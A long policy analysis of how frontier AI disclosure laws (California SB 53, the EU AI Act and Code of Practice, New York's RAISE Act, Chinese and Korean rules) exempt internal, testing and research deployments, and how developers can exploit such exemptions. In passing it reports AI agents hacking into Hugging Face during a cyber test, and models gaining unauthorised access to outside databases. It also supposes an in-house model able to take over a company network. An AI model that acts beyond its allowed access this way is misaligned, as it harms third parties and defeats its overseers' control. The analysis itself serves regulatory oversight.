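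Some AI research passes both. Safety researchers train "model organisms", deliberately flawed models, to study failures such as hidden objectives in the laboratory. Others train small models to work out how a network computes its answers. Pistillo mentions a small OpenAI model that resembles the long-outdated GPT-2. Developing training methods that fix weaknesses in current products, or software that uses the company's chips more efficiently, would count as product research.

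Pistillo admits that both criteria have trouble with harder cases. Scale is a poor guide to whether work is scientific, since the paper in which one team at CERN's Large Hadron Collider announced the Higgs boson had about 3,000 authors. Purpose is also hard to judge when a general discovery about learning can end up in next year's commercial model. If Larkfield's L1 invents a better training method and Larkfield publishes it, the work looks like science until the company uses the method to train L2. A regulator would exempt L1 if it looked only at the paper, but probably not if it looked at the company's plans.

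Academics, by contrast, complain that the exclusion protects them too little. Wernick and Meding (2026), in *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms*, point out that Article 2(6) covers putting a model into service but not placing it on the market. Machine-learning conferences encourage researchers to publish their code and models with their papers, and uploading a model to a public repository may count as making it available on the market, even free of charge. A university group could train a model purely for science, stay outside the Act while its members use it, and come under the Act when it publishes the model. This depends largely on whether the upload is a "commercial activity", a term that Wernick and Meding find ambiguous too.

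The worry is reasonable, but it has little to do with frontier evaluations. The European Commission presumes in its guidelines that a model is general-purpose only above 10^23 training operations, and the duty to evaluate for systemic risk normally starts at 10^25. Few universities could pay for such a training run. Most academics alter an existing model instead, and in the Commission's view they become providers of the new version only if they use more than about a third of the original training computation. Wernick and Meding have a stronger point about AI systems. A research group that puts a hiring tool online as a demonstration could face the rules for high-risk systems, which apply regardless of computation.

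### When a Model Report is due

The AI Act requires providers of systemic-risk models to evaluate them, reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. It leaves most of the detail to the Code of Practice. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't sign must convince the Commission that it complies by other adequate means.

The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires a company to first describe its general approach in a Safety and Security Framework, the EU counterpart of a frontier AI framework. The company must confirm the Framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model and at least two weeks before placing that model on the market. It must then send the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. During development, the company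 runs lighter tests at points it chooses, such as when training reaches a certain amount of computation. It must complete a full risk assessment before placing the model on the market.

The Model Report is due by the time the company places the model on the market, but the Code lets a company submit the full report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. The full report is therefore not a strict condition of launch, although law firm summaries such as BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describe it as one. A company that uses the extension must provide an interim report without delay, explaining why it considers the risks acceptable. The public could be using the model for up to three weeks before the regulator has all the evidence for that conclusion.

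The Code handles some of Larkfield's later steps better than Californian law does. Larkfield already places L1 on the market when it gives the model to twelve banks, if one of them is in the Union. The Commission considers L1 the same model when Larkfield later publishes the weights, so publication is not a new placing on the market. But a signatory must update its Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification for accepting the risks no longer holds. If Larkfield had called L1 acceptable because it could cut off any bank that misused it, that justification fails once anyone can download the model. The same rule applies if a few days of extra training give L1 a dangerous new ability, however little computation the training took. A signatory must also update the reports for its most capable models on the market at least every six months, with some exceptions.

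A model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, typically one that has already been through the full assessment, faces fewer requirements. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences, and the company must know of no other difference that would raise the risk. The company then doesn't need independent outside evaluators for that risk, and it may skip the six-monthly update if the model meets the test for every risk the company has identified. This relief depends on what the model can do, regardless of who uses it. It should help with cheaper or smaller versions of an existing model but rarely with a new flagship, which companies usually build to outperform the last one.

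Companies send Model Reports to the AI Office, which must treat them as confidential. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), companies publish high-level summaries of their Frameworks and Model Reports when this is needed to reduce risks, and "similarly safe or safer" models are also exempt from this publication requirement. California's public summary requirement has no such condition.

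### Why an internal model may produce no report

Even if Pistillo is right that the Act covers L1 while only Larkfield's engineers in Dublin use it for research, Larkfield may never file a Model Report. The Code ties the report to placing a model on the market, and Larkfield's lawyers will argue that this has not happened, because no product depends on L1 and the research affects nobody's rights. The AI Office can't dispute that if it doesn't know about L1. If Larkfield never signed the Code, it has no Model Report to file in any case. It would still have to evaluate L1 and keep documentation, which the AI Office could request, but only if the Office knew about L1.

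If Larkfield signed the Code because of an older model that it already sells, the AI Office would know somewhat more. The Framework has to take in-house models into account, though it describes only processes. As Pistillo notes, the Model Report on the older model must also describe how the company uses that model to develop or oversee other models, and how it intends to improve it over the next six months, including with the help of other AI. An attentive official might infer from this that something like L1 exists, but still would not know whether L1 can take over a company network.

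The result changes if L1 starts running the servers behind Larkfield's chatbot. On the Commission's reading, this places L1 on the market, and a signatory must then provide a full Model Report even though no customer ever sends L1 a message. Larkfield would have to recognize that this internal change had triggered a duty under European law.

### China and South Korea

China's rules exempt much more. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, apply to services for the public in mainland China. Article 2 expressly exempts companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public there. Internal use and closed testing are therefore exempt, with no condition about essential processes or people's rights.

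The test differs from California's, where giving any third party access can be enough. If Larkfield gave L1 to twelve Chinese banks to work on their own software, it could argue that twelve selected companies are not "the public", though the measures do not define the term. The exemption also removes a different kind of duty. The measures require a security assessment and a filing with the authorities for services that could influence public opinion, and much of the concern is about the content the service might show its users. They do not require a public report on whether a model could help with a cyberattack.

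South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, excludes AI developed and used solely for national defence or national security, within limits set by presidential decree. "Solely" is about as strict as the EU's "exclusively", but the Korean exclusion refers to AI in general, so it avoids the EU question of whether the exemption covers the model inside a military system.

The Korean act also requires operators of the largest systems, those above a computing threshold set in the decree, to identify, assess and reduce risks over the system's whole life and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. A 2025 draft of the decree exempted AI that a company uses only for its own internal business from the separate duty to tell users that they are dealing with AI. That exemption is sensible, since a company's own engineers know what they are using, but it does not extend to the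 safety duty. Whether the safety duty covers a very large in-house system depends on whether a company that serves only itself counts as an operator under the act.

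## How is a list of exempt categories drawn up and revised?

A legislature can exempt deployments by fixing categories in advance, which legal theorists call a rule. It can also state a general principle for officials or courts to apply to each case afterwards, which they call a standard. "No report is due when fewer than 100 people get access" is a rule, while "no report is due when it would serve no useful purpose" is a standard. Real exemptions often combine the two. California fixed a category in advance when it exempted access for testers, but someone still has to decide afterwards whether testing was the developer's "primary purpose".

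### Rules and standards

According to *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992), a rule typically takes more work to create than a standard, because lawmakers have to determine the right answer before any case arises. A standard tends to take more work to use, because every developer has to interpret it before acting, and a regulator or court has to interpret it again when judging what the developer did.

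Lawmakers work out what a rule requires once, when they write it, but a standard leaves developers and regulators to do that work in every case. Rules therefore make more sense the more often similar cases come up. Suppose a good rule costs $2 million more to write than a standard and saves $20,000 in legal work per deployment (both numbers are invented). It pays for itself after 100 deployments. If the deployments aren't similar, though, the rule will exempt some that should need a report and require one for others that shouldn't. Kaplow adds that people are more likely to do what the law intends when they can find out cheaply what it requires, which also favours rules.

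Frontier deployments don't obviously fit this condition. Mondaq counted only a handful of models above the state threshold in 2026, and Larkfield's eight deployments of L1 had little in common. California's lawmakers wrote their definition in 2025, before Anthropic had given Mythos Preview to selected partners or OpenAI had published 722 manuscripts from a model that nobody outside the company could use. By Kaplow's reasoning, cases this rare and unusual are better left to a standard.

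Rules still make sense for much of the field. A company that adjusts its internal models every week faces 52 similar decisions a year for each model. California's public report is due by launch, so a ruling two years later would come too late. A standard also becomes clearer only as courts and regulators apply it, and with so few developers, years could pass before anyone rules on what "primary purpose" means. The best list would probably have fixed rules for routine updates and ordinary testing, and a standard for unusual cases, provided that somebody has the job of applying the standard.

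### How common exemptions are

*Unrules* (Coglianese, Scheffler and Walters, 2021) used software to search American federal law for words that impose or lift obligations, and found about one that lifts an obligation for every five or six that impose one. It calls exceptions written into a rule "carveouts" and waivers that an agency grants to individual applicants "dispensations". California's exemption for testers is a carveout. The EU AI Office can grant a dispensation when it waives the duties of a company above the computing threshold.

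The count may well understate how much the law exempts, because a search for words such as "exempt" or "waiver" would miss an exemption contained in a definition, like California's exemption for internal use.

An exemption can also grow far beyond its original purpose. American law requires a rigorous review of new medical devices, but a device that is "substantially equivalent" to an approved one can take a shorter route, known as 510(k). Coglianese and colleagues report that only about 1% of devices reach the market through the full review, and that 70% of recalls of high-risk devices from 2005 to 2009 involved products that took the shorter route. The recall figure alone doesn't show that the shorter route is riskier, because it would be unremarkable if about 70% of high-risk devices had taken that route. SB 53's exemption for minor updates could expand in a similar way.

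Their other example involves a misjudged risk rather than abuse. In 1973 the Environmental Protection Agency exempted ships from water-pollution requirements because, as one official later put it, the agency did not think the area important at the time. The agency left the exemption in place, and ships went on releasing ballast water into the Great Lakes for decades. They brought in zebra mussels, which clog drainage pipes and cause millions of dollars in damage a year.

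### A cost test with invented numbers

A simple test is to exempt a category if the expected benefits of its reports are smaller than the drawbacks. The drawbacks include the staff time the reports take and any trade secrets or security details they would reveal. Most of the benefit comes from the chance that someone learns of a danger in time to act on it.

Suppose a legislature is considering exempting access for academic biologists, which developers give 100 times a year. The numbers here are invented. Each report would cost $200,000, or $20 million in total. In 99 cases the model is harmless in the biologists' hands, and a report is worth $50,000 to the public. In the remaining case the model can give expert help with a dangerous pathogen. A report on that case has a 10% chance of averting $100 million in damage, so it is worth $10 million. The 100 reports are together worth $14.95 million,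 which is $5.05 million less than they cost, so the test supports the exemption.

But the report on the dangerous case is worth 50 times what it costs. Exempting only the 99 harmless cases would save a net $14.85 million, which is $9.8 million more than exempting all 100. A quick check that finds the dangerous case would therefore be worth up to $98,000 per deployment. If the check finds it only 70% of the time, the limit falls to $68,600.

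The exemption will also attract deployments that don't belong in it. Suppose that six times a year a developer relabels a deal with a drug company as an academic collaboration, and that each of the lost reports would have been worth $1.1 million. The public loses $6.6 million in value and the developers save $1.2 million, a net loss of $5.4 million. This is more than the $5.05 million that the exemption saved, so the legislature should now reject it. In general, an exemption passes the corrected test only if

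n × (c − v) > m × (w − c)

where n is the number of deployments that truly belong in the category, c is the cost of a report, v is the average value of their reports, m is the number of deployments that developers relabel, and w is the average value of the reports lost that way. The value of w is likely to be high, because a developer has most to gain from relabelling a deployment when the report would be embarrassing.

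The result depends heavily on the chance that a report averts damage, which nobody can measure well. If the dangerous case threatened $1 billion in damage, roughly SB 53's threshold for catastrophic property damage, a chance of just over 1.5% that the report averts it would be enough to reject the exemption, even with no relabelling. A sceptic could argue that the true chance is far lower, because a Californian report doesn't stop a launch and helps only if someone acts on it. The test can't settle that disagreement, but it shows that the disagreement matters more than the exact cost of writing a report.

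### Six drafting devices

Once lawmakers have chosen a category, they need a condition that separates it from everything else. The table compares six ways to do this, using L1 for the examples.

| Device | Example | What is easy to verify | What is easy to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Access to L1 mainly for evaluation | Whether the contract mentions evaluation | The real reason: Larkfield can call a commercial trial a test |
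| Recipient | Access for accredited universities | Whether the university is accredited | Who benefits: a drug company can fund the laboratory that gets L1 |
| Custody | The weights stay with Larkfield | Where copies are, if inspectors can look | The scale of use: millions of people can use a model on Larkfield's servers |
| Number of users | Fewer than 100 users | The number of accounts in the logs | What counts as a user: one account can serve a whole bank |
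| Duration | Access for less than 60 days | The start and end dates | Renewals, or a new version that restarts the clock |
| Exclusion from the exemption | Internal use is exempt unless L1 helps to train its successor | Depends on the fact that triggers the exclusion | Anything that Larkfield defines or measures itself |

Four criteria for comparing such devices appear in *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report* (Weil, Arnold and colleagues, 2025). In it, staff of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) respond to a draft report by the working group that Newsom set up after vetoing an earlier bill. They recommend that lawmakers consider how closely a definition tracks the risk, how hard it is to circumvent, how clearly a company can predict whether it is covered, and how well the definition will stay accurate or adapt over time. They wrote the criteria for deciding which models a law should cover,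 and they rate training computation highly on most of them, but lower on flexibility.

The same four criteria apply to deployments, and no condition for exemption does well on all of them. Limits on the number of users or on duration are clear, and lawmakers can easily change the figures later. But they track risk badly, since a few engineers can put a model to riskier use than thousands of office staff. Purpose tracks risk better, because testers have a professional reason to look for dangers and report them to the developer, but it is the easiest condition to fake. Custody covers one large risk, the loss of control over the weights, but almost no others.

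Exclusions from an exemption are the most promising device, because they can keep disclosure mandatory for a dangerous case within a category that is safe on average. Recital 97 of the EU's AI Act may contain one, if "always" means that systemic-risk models never get the exemption for internal processes. Choosing what triggers the exclusion is difficult. Suppose internal use is exempt unless the model can complete a simulated cyberattack. An outsider would need the test results to know whether the exclusion applies, but the exemption keeps those results from the public. An auditor could at least check triggers that leave other evidence, such as whether the model has write access to the company's training code, without repeating the evaluation.

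Lawmakers can also combine conditions. An exemption for access that is mainly for testing, involves fewer than 100 people and ends within 60 days is much harder to abuse than one based on purpose alone, because Larkfield couldn't fit a commercial launch into it. However, some honest testing won't qualify, such as a study that takes four months. Kaplow's article separates how detailed a law is from whether lawmakers decide its content before or after the event. An exemption with three conditions is more complicated than one with a single condition, but a developer can still check it before giving access if each condition is fixed in advance.

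Weil and colleagues also suggest two alternatives to full exemption, lighter duties for favoured groups and processes through which a company can earn relief, for example after months of use in which its model hasn't materially contributed to a given risk. These processes differ in who decides, how rigid the criteria are, whether the company must provide evidence, whether relief is temporary, and whether it is automatic.

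### How the definition of "deploy" changed

SB 1047, the Californian bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, did not define "deploy". The text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) would have required a developer to assess a model before making it available for commercial or public use, and before using the model itself for any purpose "not exclusively related to the training or reasonable evaluation" of the model or to legal compliance. Larkfield would therefore have had to assess L1 before its engineers used it to write ordinary product code. It would also have had to record its tests in enough detail for others to repeat them, but the bill did not require it to publish those records.

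SB 53 replaced this trigger with the current definition, which does not cover the developer's own use. It also loosened the purpose test. Under SB 1047, if Larkfield had evaluated L1 by having it fix bugs in the company's real software, the second purpose, fixing the bugs, would have triggered the duty to assess. Under SB 53, only the main reason for giving an outsider access counts.

SB 53 is broader than its predecessor, SB 1047, in that it clearly covers private, free use by third parties. If Larkfield lets a charity use L1 privately and free of charge, SB 53 requires a report because the charity is a third party. Under SB 1047, Larkfield could have argued that this was neither commercial nor public use. SB 53 is therefore not simply a weaker version of SB 1047, as some companies and commentators describe it, although the removal of internal use matters far more.

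The treatment of internal use came at least partly from bargaining. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) explained in September that lawmakers had narrowed SB 53 to address its opponents' concerns. They moved internal-use assessments from public to confidential reporting, dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue limit for large developers from $100 million to $500 million. The committee had added that limit only in July, to avoid overburdening smaller startups. This history doesn't show that the exemption is wrong, but it would be a mistake to assume that lawmakers arrived at it through a cost test.

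Illinois then copied the definition with one added word, and New York probably adopted it too when it amended the RAISE Act in March 2026. A compromise among California lawmakers therefore shapes exemptions outside the state.

### Reviewing the definitions

Section 22757.14 of SB 53, in the text published by AGORA, requires California's Department of Technology to review the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" by January 1, 2027, and every year after that. These definitions determine which models and companies the act covers. The review does not extend to "deploy" or "catastrophic risk". The Legislature can amend those terms at any time, but this section does not require any agency to check whether the exemptions still make sense.

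When it reviews the act's definitions, the department must consider whether a company can tell before it trains or deploys a model that the law will cover it. It must also aim for definitions that are simple to apply and that people other than the developer can verify. "Deploy" would only partly meet these criteria. Larkfield usually knows who will get L1 before it gives them access, and in most cases it is easy to tell whether the recipient is a third party. But one of the act's main exemptions depends on the developer's primary purpose, and an outsider has no good way to verify Larkfield's.

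The power to revise has also weakened with each version. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have required a state agency to update the definition of a covered model every year through binding regulations, subject to approval by a new board. (The enrolled text contradicts Weil and colleagues, who state that the final SB 1047 allowed no updates except for inflation.) An earlier version of SB 53 let the Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers the bill covered. Under the final act, the Department of Technology can only advise the Legislature.

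As far as the public record shows, the California Department of Technology has not yet published any recommendations. It took comments until June 1, 2026, through a form with a field for each of the three definitions and another for optional input, where commenters could have raised the term "deploy". In August 2026, the state's register of agency reports, California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, listed no report as filed. The first report is due in January 2027.

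LawAI's staff regard updating as perhaps the most important part of an AI policy, because without it a law may soon stop covering what lawmakers had in mind. They recommend regular reviews by a body with enough expertise, and a purpose clause that limits how far an update can go. They also want any exemption for open-source models to be revisable if new evidence shows that such models add materially to a risk. The same approach would suit the term "deploy", which the Legislature could add to the department's yearly review, with a clause stating that exemptions should cover only deployments whose reports would reveal little about catastrophic risk.

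California may change the law by another route first. In November 2026 the state's Government Operations Agency published "AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond", a set of recommendations prepared with outside experts. They include independent testing through all stages of training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Under these recommendations, a developer that kept its model in-house would still have to let outsiders test it. The testing organisations would give their unredacted findings to state regulators, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, but not necessarily to the public. Unless lawmakers also changed the definition of "deploy", an in-house model would still need no transparency report.

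Another recommendation, which does not depend on the definition, would require developers to disclose how much computing they use to automate AI development. This would reveal something about internal use whether or not a third party ever got the model. The recommendations are not binding. Legislators can propose new bills from December 7, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

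## Who decides that an exemption applies, and who checks?

The developer usually decides whether a deployment is exempt, and it doesn't have to tell anyone. When Larkfield gives a testing institute access to L1, its lawyers read California's definition of "deploy" and conclude that the access is exempt because its primary purpose is testing. SB 53 doesn't require them to write that conclusion down. If the institute is really a customer trying out the product, the conclusion is wrong, but nothing in this procedure alerts California.

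Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement depends on media reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. The group was campaigning against SB 53 as a national model. Kwon and Casper were not, but they also find no independent verification mechanism in the California or New York law.

Officials sometimes learn about an in-house model through an accident, but only after the harm is done. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, recounts how OpenAI agents hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their cyber abilities in July 2026. Most of the agents were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI had not released.

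### Four stronger procedures

A law can make a developer do more than decide in silence. The table lists four ways, from the weakest to the strongest.

| Procedure | What Larkfield does when the institute gets L1 | Who could notice a false claim |
|---|---|---|
| Written record | Writes down which exemption it relies on and why, and keeps the file | An investigator who already has a reason to ask |
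| Notice | Sends the same page to the authority | Officials, without a tip |
| Public registration | Enters the claim in a public database | Journalists, competitors and the institute's own staff as well |
| Prior approval | Applies, and waits for a decision before it gives access | Officials, before the access starts |

California and New York already use two of these procedures for changes to the schedule for internal-use summaries. According to a guide to the RAISE Act in the National Law Review, a developer that wants to depart from the usual three months only has to notify California, but in New York it needs the regulator's agreement. Neither state requires even a written record when a developer decides that it owes no public report.

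The same guide advises companies to prepare a "coverage memorandum" that records their computing assumptions, their connections to New York and any exceptions they rely on. Careful companies will probably have such a file already, so a legal duty to keep one would add little work for them. The duty would, however, make the record harder to withhold, whereas a company may be able to claim legal privilege over a private memo written by its lawyers.

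The authority first learns of a claimed exemption from the developer's notice, and reading notices takes little staff time. Suppose developers claim 100 exemptions a year and an official needs two hours to read each notice (both numbers are invented). That is 200 hours, about a ninth of one person's working year. If the authority had to approve each claim in advance and each approval took 40 hours, it would need more than two full-time officials. Prior approval would also delay the tests. A month's wait would roughly double the total time for a test that takes the EU Code's twenty business days.

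### The circularity argument

Kwon and Casper argue that regulators of in-house models face a circular problem. A regulator normally establishes that the law covers an activity, then demands information, assesses it and enforces the rules. To establish that the law covers an in-house model, the regulator must know how much computation the training took, what the model can do and what the company uses it for. But it is allowed to demand that information only after establishing coverage.

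Kwon and Casper's clearest example is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, the federal bill with the custody test. It would require developers to hand over code, training data and weights on request, even for some models that never leave the company. But officials would have to know which developers to ask. Kwon and Casper say a company could run a highly capable in-house model for years in breach of the bill, and officials would find out only from a whistleblower or when the company released the model.

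Some officials can investigate before they have proved that a particular act applies. Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG's Whistleblower Push* notes that New York's attorney general has broad civil authority and considerable flexibility to investigate AI companies. The companies are not hard to find either, because few firms can afford to train a frontier model and most of those few publicize it.

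The argument seems right as a description of practice, though. An official can easily list the likely developers, but not the models each one keeps in-house or what it does with them. It may be that no outsider knows about these models, and broad powers are of little use to an official who has no reason to suspect anything. The problem is milder for the other exemptions, because the testing institute knows that it has L1 and on what terms, and twelve banks are unlikely to keep a secret for long.

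### What New York's registration reveals

New York's registration duty largely solves the problem for companies. From January 1, 2027, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. Under Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, the statement must give the company's names, main office, New York offices, major owners and three contacts. The company renews it every two years, or earlier if the details change materially or the model changes owner. The regulator publishes a list of the companies that have filed.

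None of the listed details concerns models. If Larkfield had one frontier model on sale, it would file the same statement whether or not it had three more in-house. Kwon and Casper also object that registration helps the state find the developers but doesn't reveal which systems they run internally or how capable those systems are.

The regulator may be able to fix this without a new law. The section also requires the statement to contain "all the information required by the office", and Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* reports that the office can make rules. The office could try asking every company how many models above the threshold it has trained and which of them it uses only in-house. A company might object that the section already lists everything the statement must contain, but then it is hard to see why the legislature added the quoted phrase.

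Registration also starts with a self-assessment, since a company that believes it has no model in New York files nothing. The penalty for failing to file, or for leaving false information uncorrected, is $1,000 a day after notice and a hearing. A full year of penalties would be $365,000, which is small for companies with revenues above $500 million. The published list may be the better deterrent, because anyone can check it for missing names.

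### New York's office and enforcement unit

The regulator is the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), part of the state's Department of Financial Services. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) reports that DIGIT opened its registration portal on November 10, 2026. Developers will have to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that it happened or learning facts that make it reasonable to believe it did. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must also alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. The public can also report suspected incidents.

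According to the National Law Review's guide, internal-use summaries are due 30 days after the end of each calendar quarter. If Larkfield started using L1 in-house on January 1, DIGIT might not learn of it until April 30.

DIGIT is still very small. In September 2026 it had just made its first full-time hire, as WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* reported, though other department staff were already working on the act. Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ* puts the budget for implementing the act at $10.4 million, which has to cover both staff and computer systems. A new research centre at Binghamton University will help DIGIT review the companies' safety frameworks and will run its own evaluations, according to The Paypers. The centre has $55 million in donations and capital. It could be a serious check on companies if they give it access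 to their in-house models, but nothing announced so far requires them to.

Attorney General Letitia James is responsible for enforcing the RAISE Act in court. On November 17, 2026, she announced an AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency (ASSET) Unit to lead that work, according to Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026). The Legal 500's *NYAG’s New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026) noted that ten days later the unit was still looking for lawyers. The unit can investigate a suspected violation, but it will depend largely on what DIGIT receives and passes on for routine information about in-house models.

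Narayan proposes that officials in different states share confidential safety reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. The officials could then notice if Larkfield described L1 to New York but left it out of its summary to California.

### SB 53's redaction rule as a model

SB 53 requires a developer that redacts a published document to justify the redaction and keep the full text for five years, but a developer that decides it owes no report doesn't have to justify that decision or keep any records. New York also requires justification and record-keeping for redactions, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

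Lawmakers could extend the redaction rule to exemptions almost unchanged. Larkfield would state on its website that it had given an outside organisation access to an unreleased model for a month, and that it relied on the exemption for evaluation. It would keep the contract, the test plan and the access logs for five years. If an investigator later heard that the institute had paid for access and used L1 to write its own software, the investigator could compare Larkfield's written claim with the logs.

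For internal use, one record per model would be enough, rather than one for every task. The developer would update the record whenever it gave the model a new kind of access, such as permission to start training runs. If the model's existence is a trade secret, the developer could send the record to the authority instead of publishing it.

A law on exemption claims that copied this rule would also have its main weakness, that nobody has to compare the redacted text with the full one. The file may go unread for five years and then be destroyed. The law could reduce this risk by having the authority inspect a random sample of the files each year.

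### The EU's register of exemption claims

The EU already has a register of exemption claims, though for AI systems rather than frontier models. The AI Act normally treats systems for certain listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, as high-risk. Under Article 6(3), a provider may declare that its system is not high-risk because it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider must document that assessment and, under Article 49(2), register the system in an EU database.

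In November 2025 the European Commission proposed abolishing the registration duty as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws, arguing that it was a disproportionate burden for systems without significant risk. The Parliament and the Council kept the duty in the final Regulation 2026/1744 but simplified the information that providers must enter. Recital 22, in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, calls registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability". It also states that providers must still document their assessment before the system goes on the market, and that national authorities should be able to request this documentation.

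The Commission had a point about cost, since most entries in such a register will describe routine, harmless software. But its proposal would have left authorities with a right to request documents about systems they had never heard of, which is the same circular problem Kwon and Casper describe. With the register, an official who sees forty companies claim that their hiring software performs only a narrow task can request the most doubtful assessments. Article 80 of the Act lets the authority re-examine a system and fine a provider that misclassified it to escape the rules. How well this works is unknown, because the Omnibus also postponed the rules on high-risk systems.

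A company that sells a tool for sorting job applications will have to declare that it considers the tool exempt, but Larkfield can decide without telling anybody that it owes no Model Report on an in-house frontier model, even one that can take over a company network. A fully public register entry would make less sense for L1, because it would tell competitors and thieves what to look for. The EU database already has a non-public section for high-risk systems used in areas such as policing and migration, and a register of in-house frontier models could work the same way.

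### Whistleblowers and fines

Without a register, the developer's own staff are the people most likely to expose a false claim. SB 53 forbids developers to retaliate against covered employees who disclose information about catastrophic risks, and these employees can sue, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to the person who used it.

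The protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. It works better for reports of suppressed dangerous test results than for reports about exemption claims, because the person who knows that Larkfield's "test" is really a paid trial may work in sales. Kwon and Casper found no equivalent protection in the RAISE Act, although New York's attorney general has since opened a confidential portal for tips and asked AI workers to use it.

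California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation for failing to publish a required document or for making materially false statements about compliance. New York's maximum is also $1 million for a first violation, and $3 million for later ones. A ban on false statements does little against a developer that relies on an exemption without saying so. If Larkfield treats a paid trial as a test, California can punish it only for the missing report, and must first prove that the report was due. If Larkfield had to state in writing that the trial's primary purpose was evaluation, California could also punish it if that statement was materially false.

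The fines are also low. Suppose again that a report costs $200,000. A $1 million fine makes withholding it unprofitable only if the chance of getting caught is above 20%. If the report would also reveal a test result that costs Larkfield $5 million in sales, the fine would be smaller than the gain from withholding it even if Larkfield were certain to be caught. Bad publicity might still deter a well-known company, but that also depends on someone finding out.

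### Who would do the checking

The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* describes SB 53 as a bargain in which the state trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies verify the companies' claims. Singer and colleagues call the act a critical first step and recommend that California build up its capacity to evaluate models. They also want the government to receive enough information about serious incidents, noting that models have already gained unauthorised access to outside databases.

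They judge the "verify" half of the bargain more favorably than Kwon and Casper do. California officials receive companies' claims, and the attorney general can act on false ones, but the act gives officials no routine way to test a claim. The recommendation to strengthen evaluation is close to an admission of this.

Few people are qualified to do this checking, and developers want to hire them too. Since working on the Carnegie study, one of its writers has joined Anthropic and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. Another writer, Michael Chen, went to the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives the confidential summaries and probably needs several more people with his expertise.

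Private evaluators could fill part of the gap. In September 2026 Governor Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors and standards for their independence, as Random Lengths News reports. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, has pointed to a conflict of interest because evaluators sign contracts with the companies whose products they evaluate. An evaluator who tells Larkfield that its paid trial wasn't a test may not get next year's contract. New York's DIGIT office avoids this problem because large developers share its cost but don't choose who works there.

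Mandatory audits would catch a wrongly claimed exemption only if the auditor had a list of the deployments for which Larkfield decided that no report was due. An auditor who checks only whether Larkfield followed its own framework could approve everything and still miss the exemption. Illinois will require audits from 2028. Lawmakers left them out of SB 53, though its author, Scott Wiener, expects that they could return under the next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

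## How can a developer use an exemption to avoid disclosure?

A developer can often keep its test results private without making a false claim, by arranging a deployment so that an exemption applies. Suppose Larkfield wants to earn money from L1 without publishing a report. If it sells twelve banks access and calls the sale a test, it breaks California's law. But it may well stay within the law if its own engineers run L1 on the banks' code and send each bank a list of flaws, even though the banks get much the same benefit.

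Legal scholars call conduct like this flaw-finding service "avoision", because it falls between lawful avoidance and unlawful evasion. Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, apply the term to the EU's AI Act. They count conduct as avoision only if it passes three tests:

- it complies with the letter of the law
- it runs contrary to the law's intent
- it makes economic sense, for example because it saves compliance costs

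The test of intent is the hardest to apply because lawmakers usually have several aims. The AI Act is meant to promote innovation as well as prevent harm, so a company that moves work into an exempt research division can claim to promote innovation while it undermines the effort to prevent harm. In California, a developer that keeps a model in-house and submits its confidential summaries is doing what lawmakers agreed to when they narrowed SB 53.

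Yew and colleagues sort avoision into three levels. At the level of scope, a company tries to stay outside the law. It might run its model outside the EU and have an employee there read the output and make the decision that affects Europeans, so that arguably nobody uses the output in the EU. At the level of exemptions, the company accepts that the law covers its field but fits its work into an exemption, such as the one for research. At the level of categories, it accepts some duties but tries to qualify for a category with fewer of them, for example by keeping a model just under a computing threshold. California's disclosure rules have openings at all three levels. The definition of "deploy" limits the scope of the public report, the exception for testers is an exemption, and "substantially modified" is a category.

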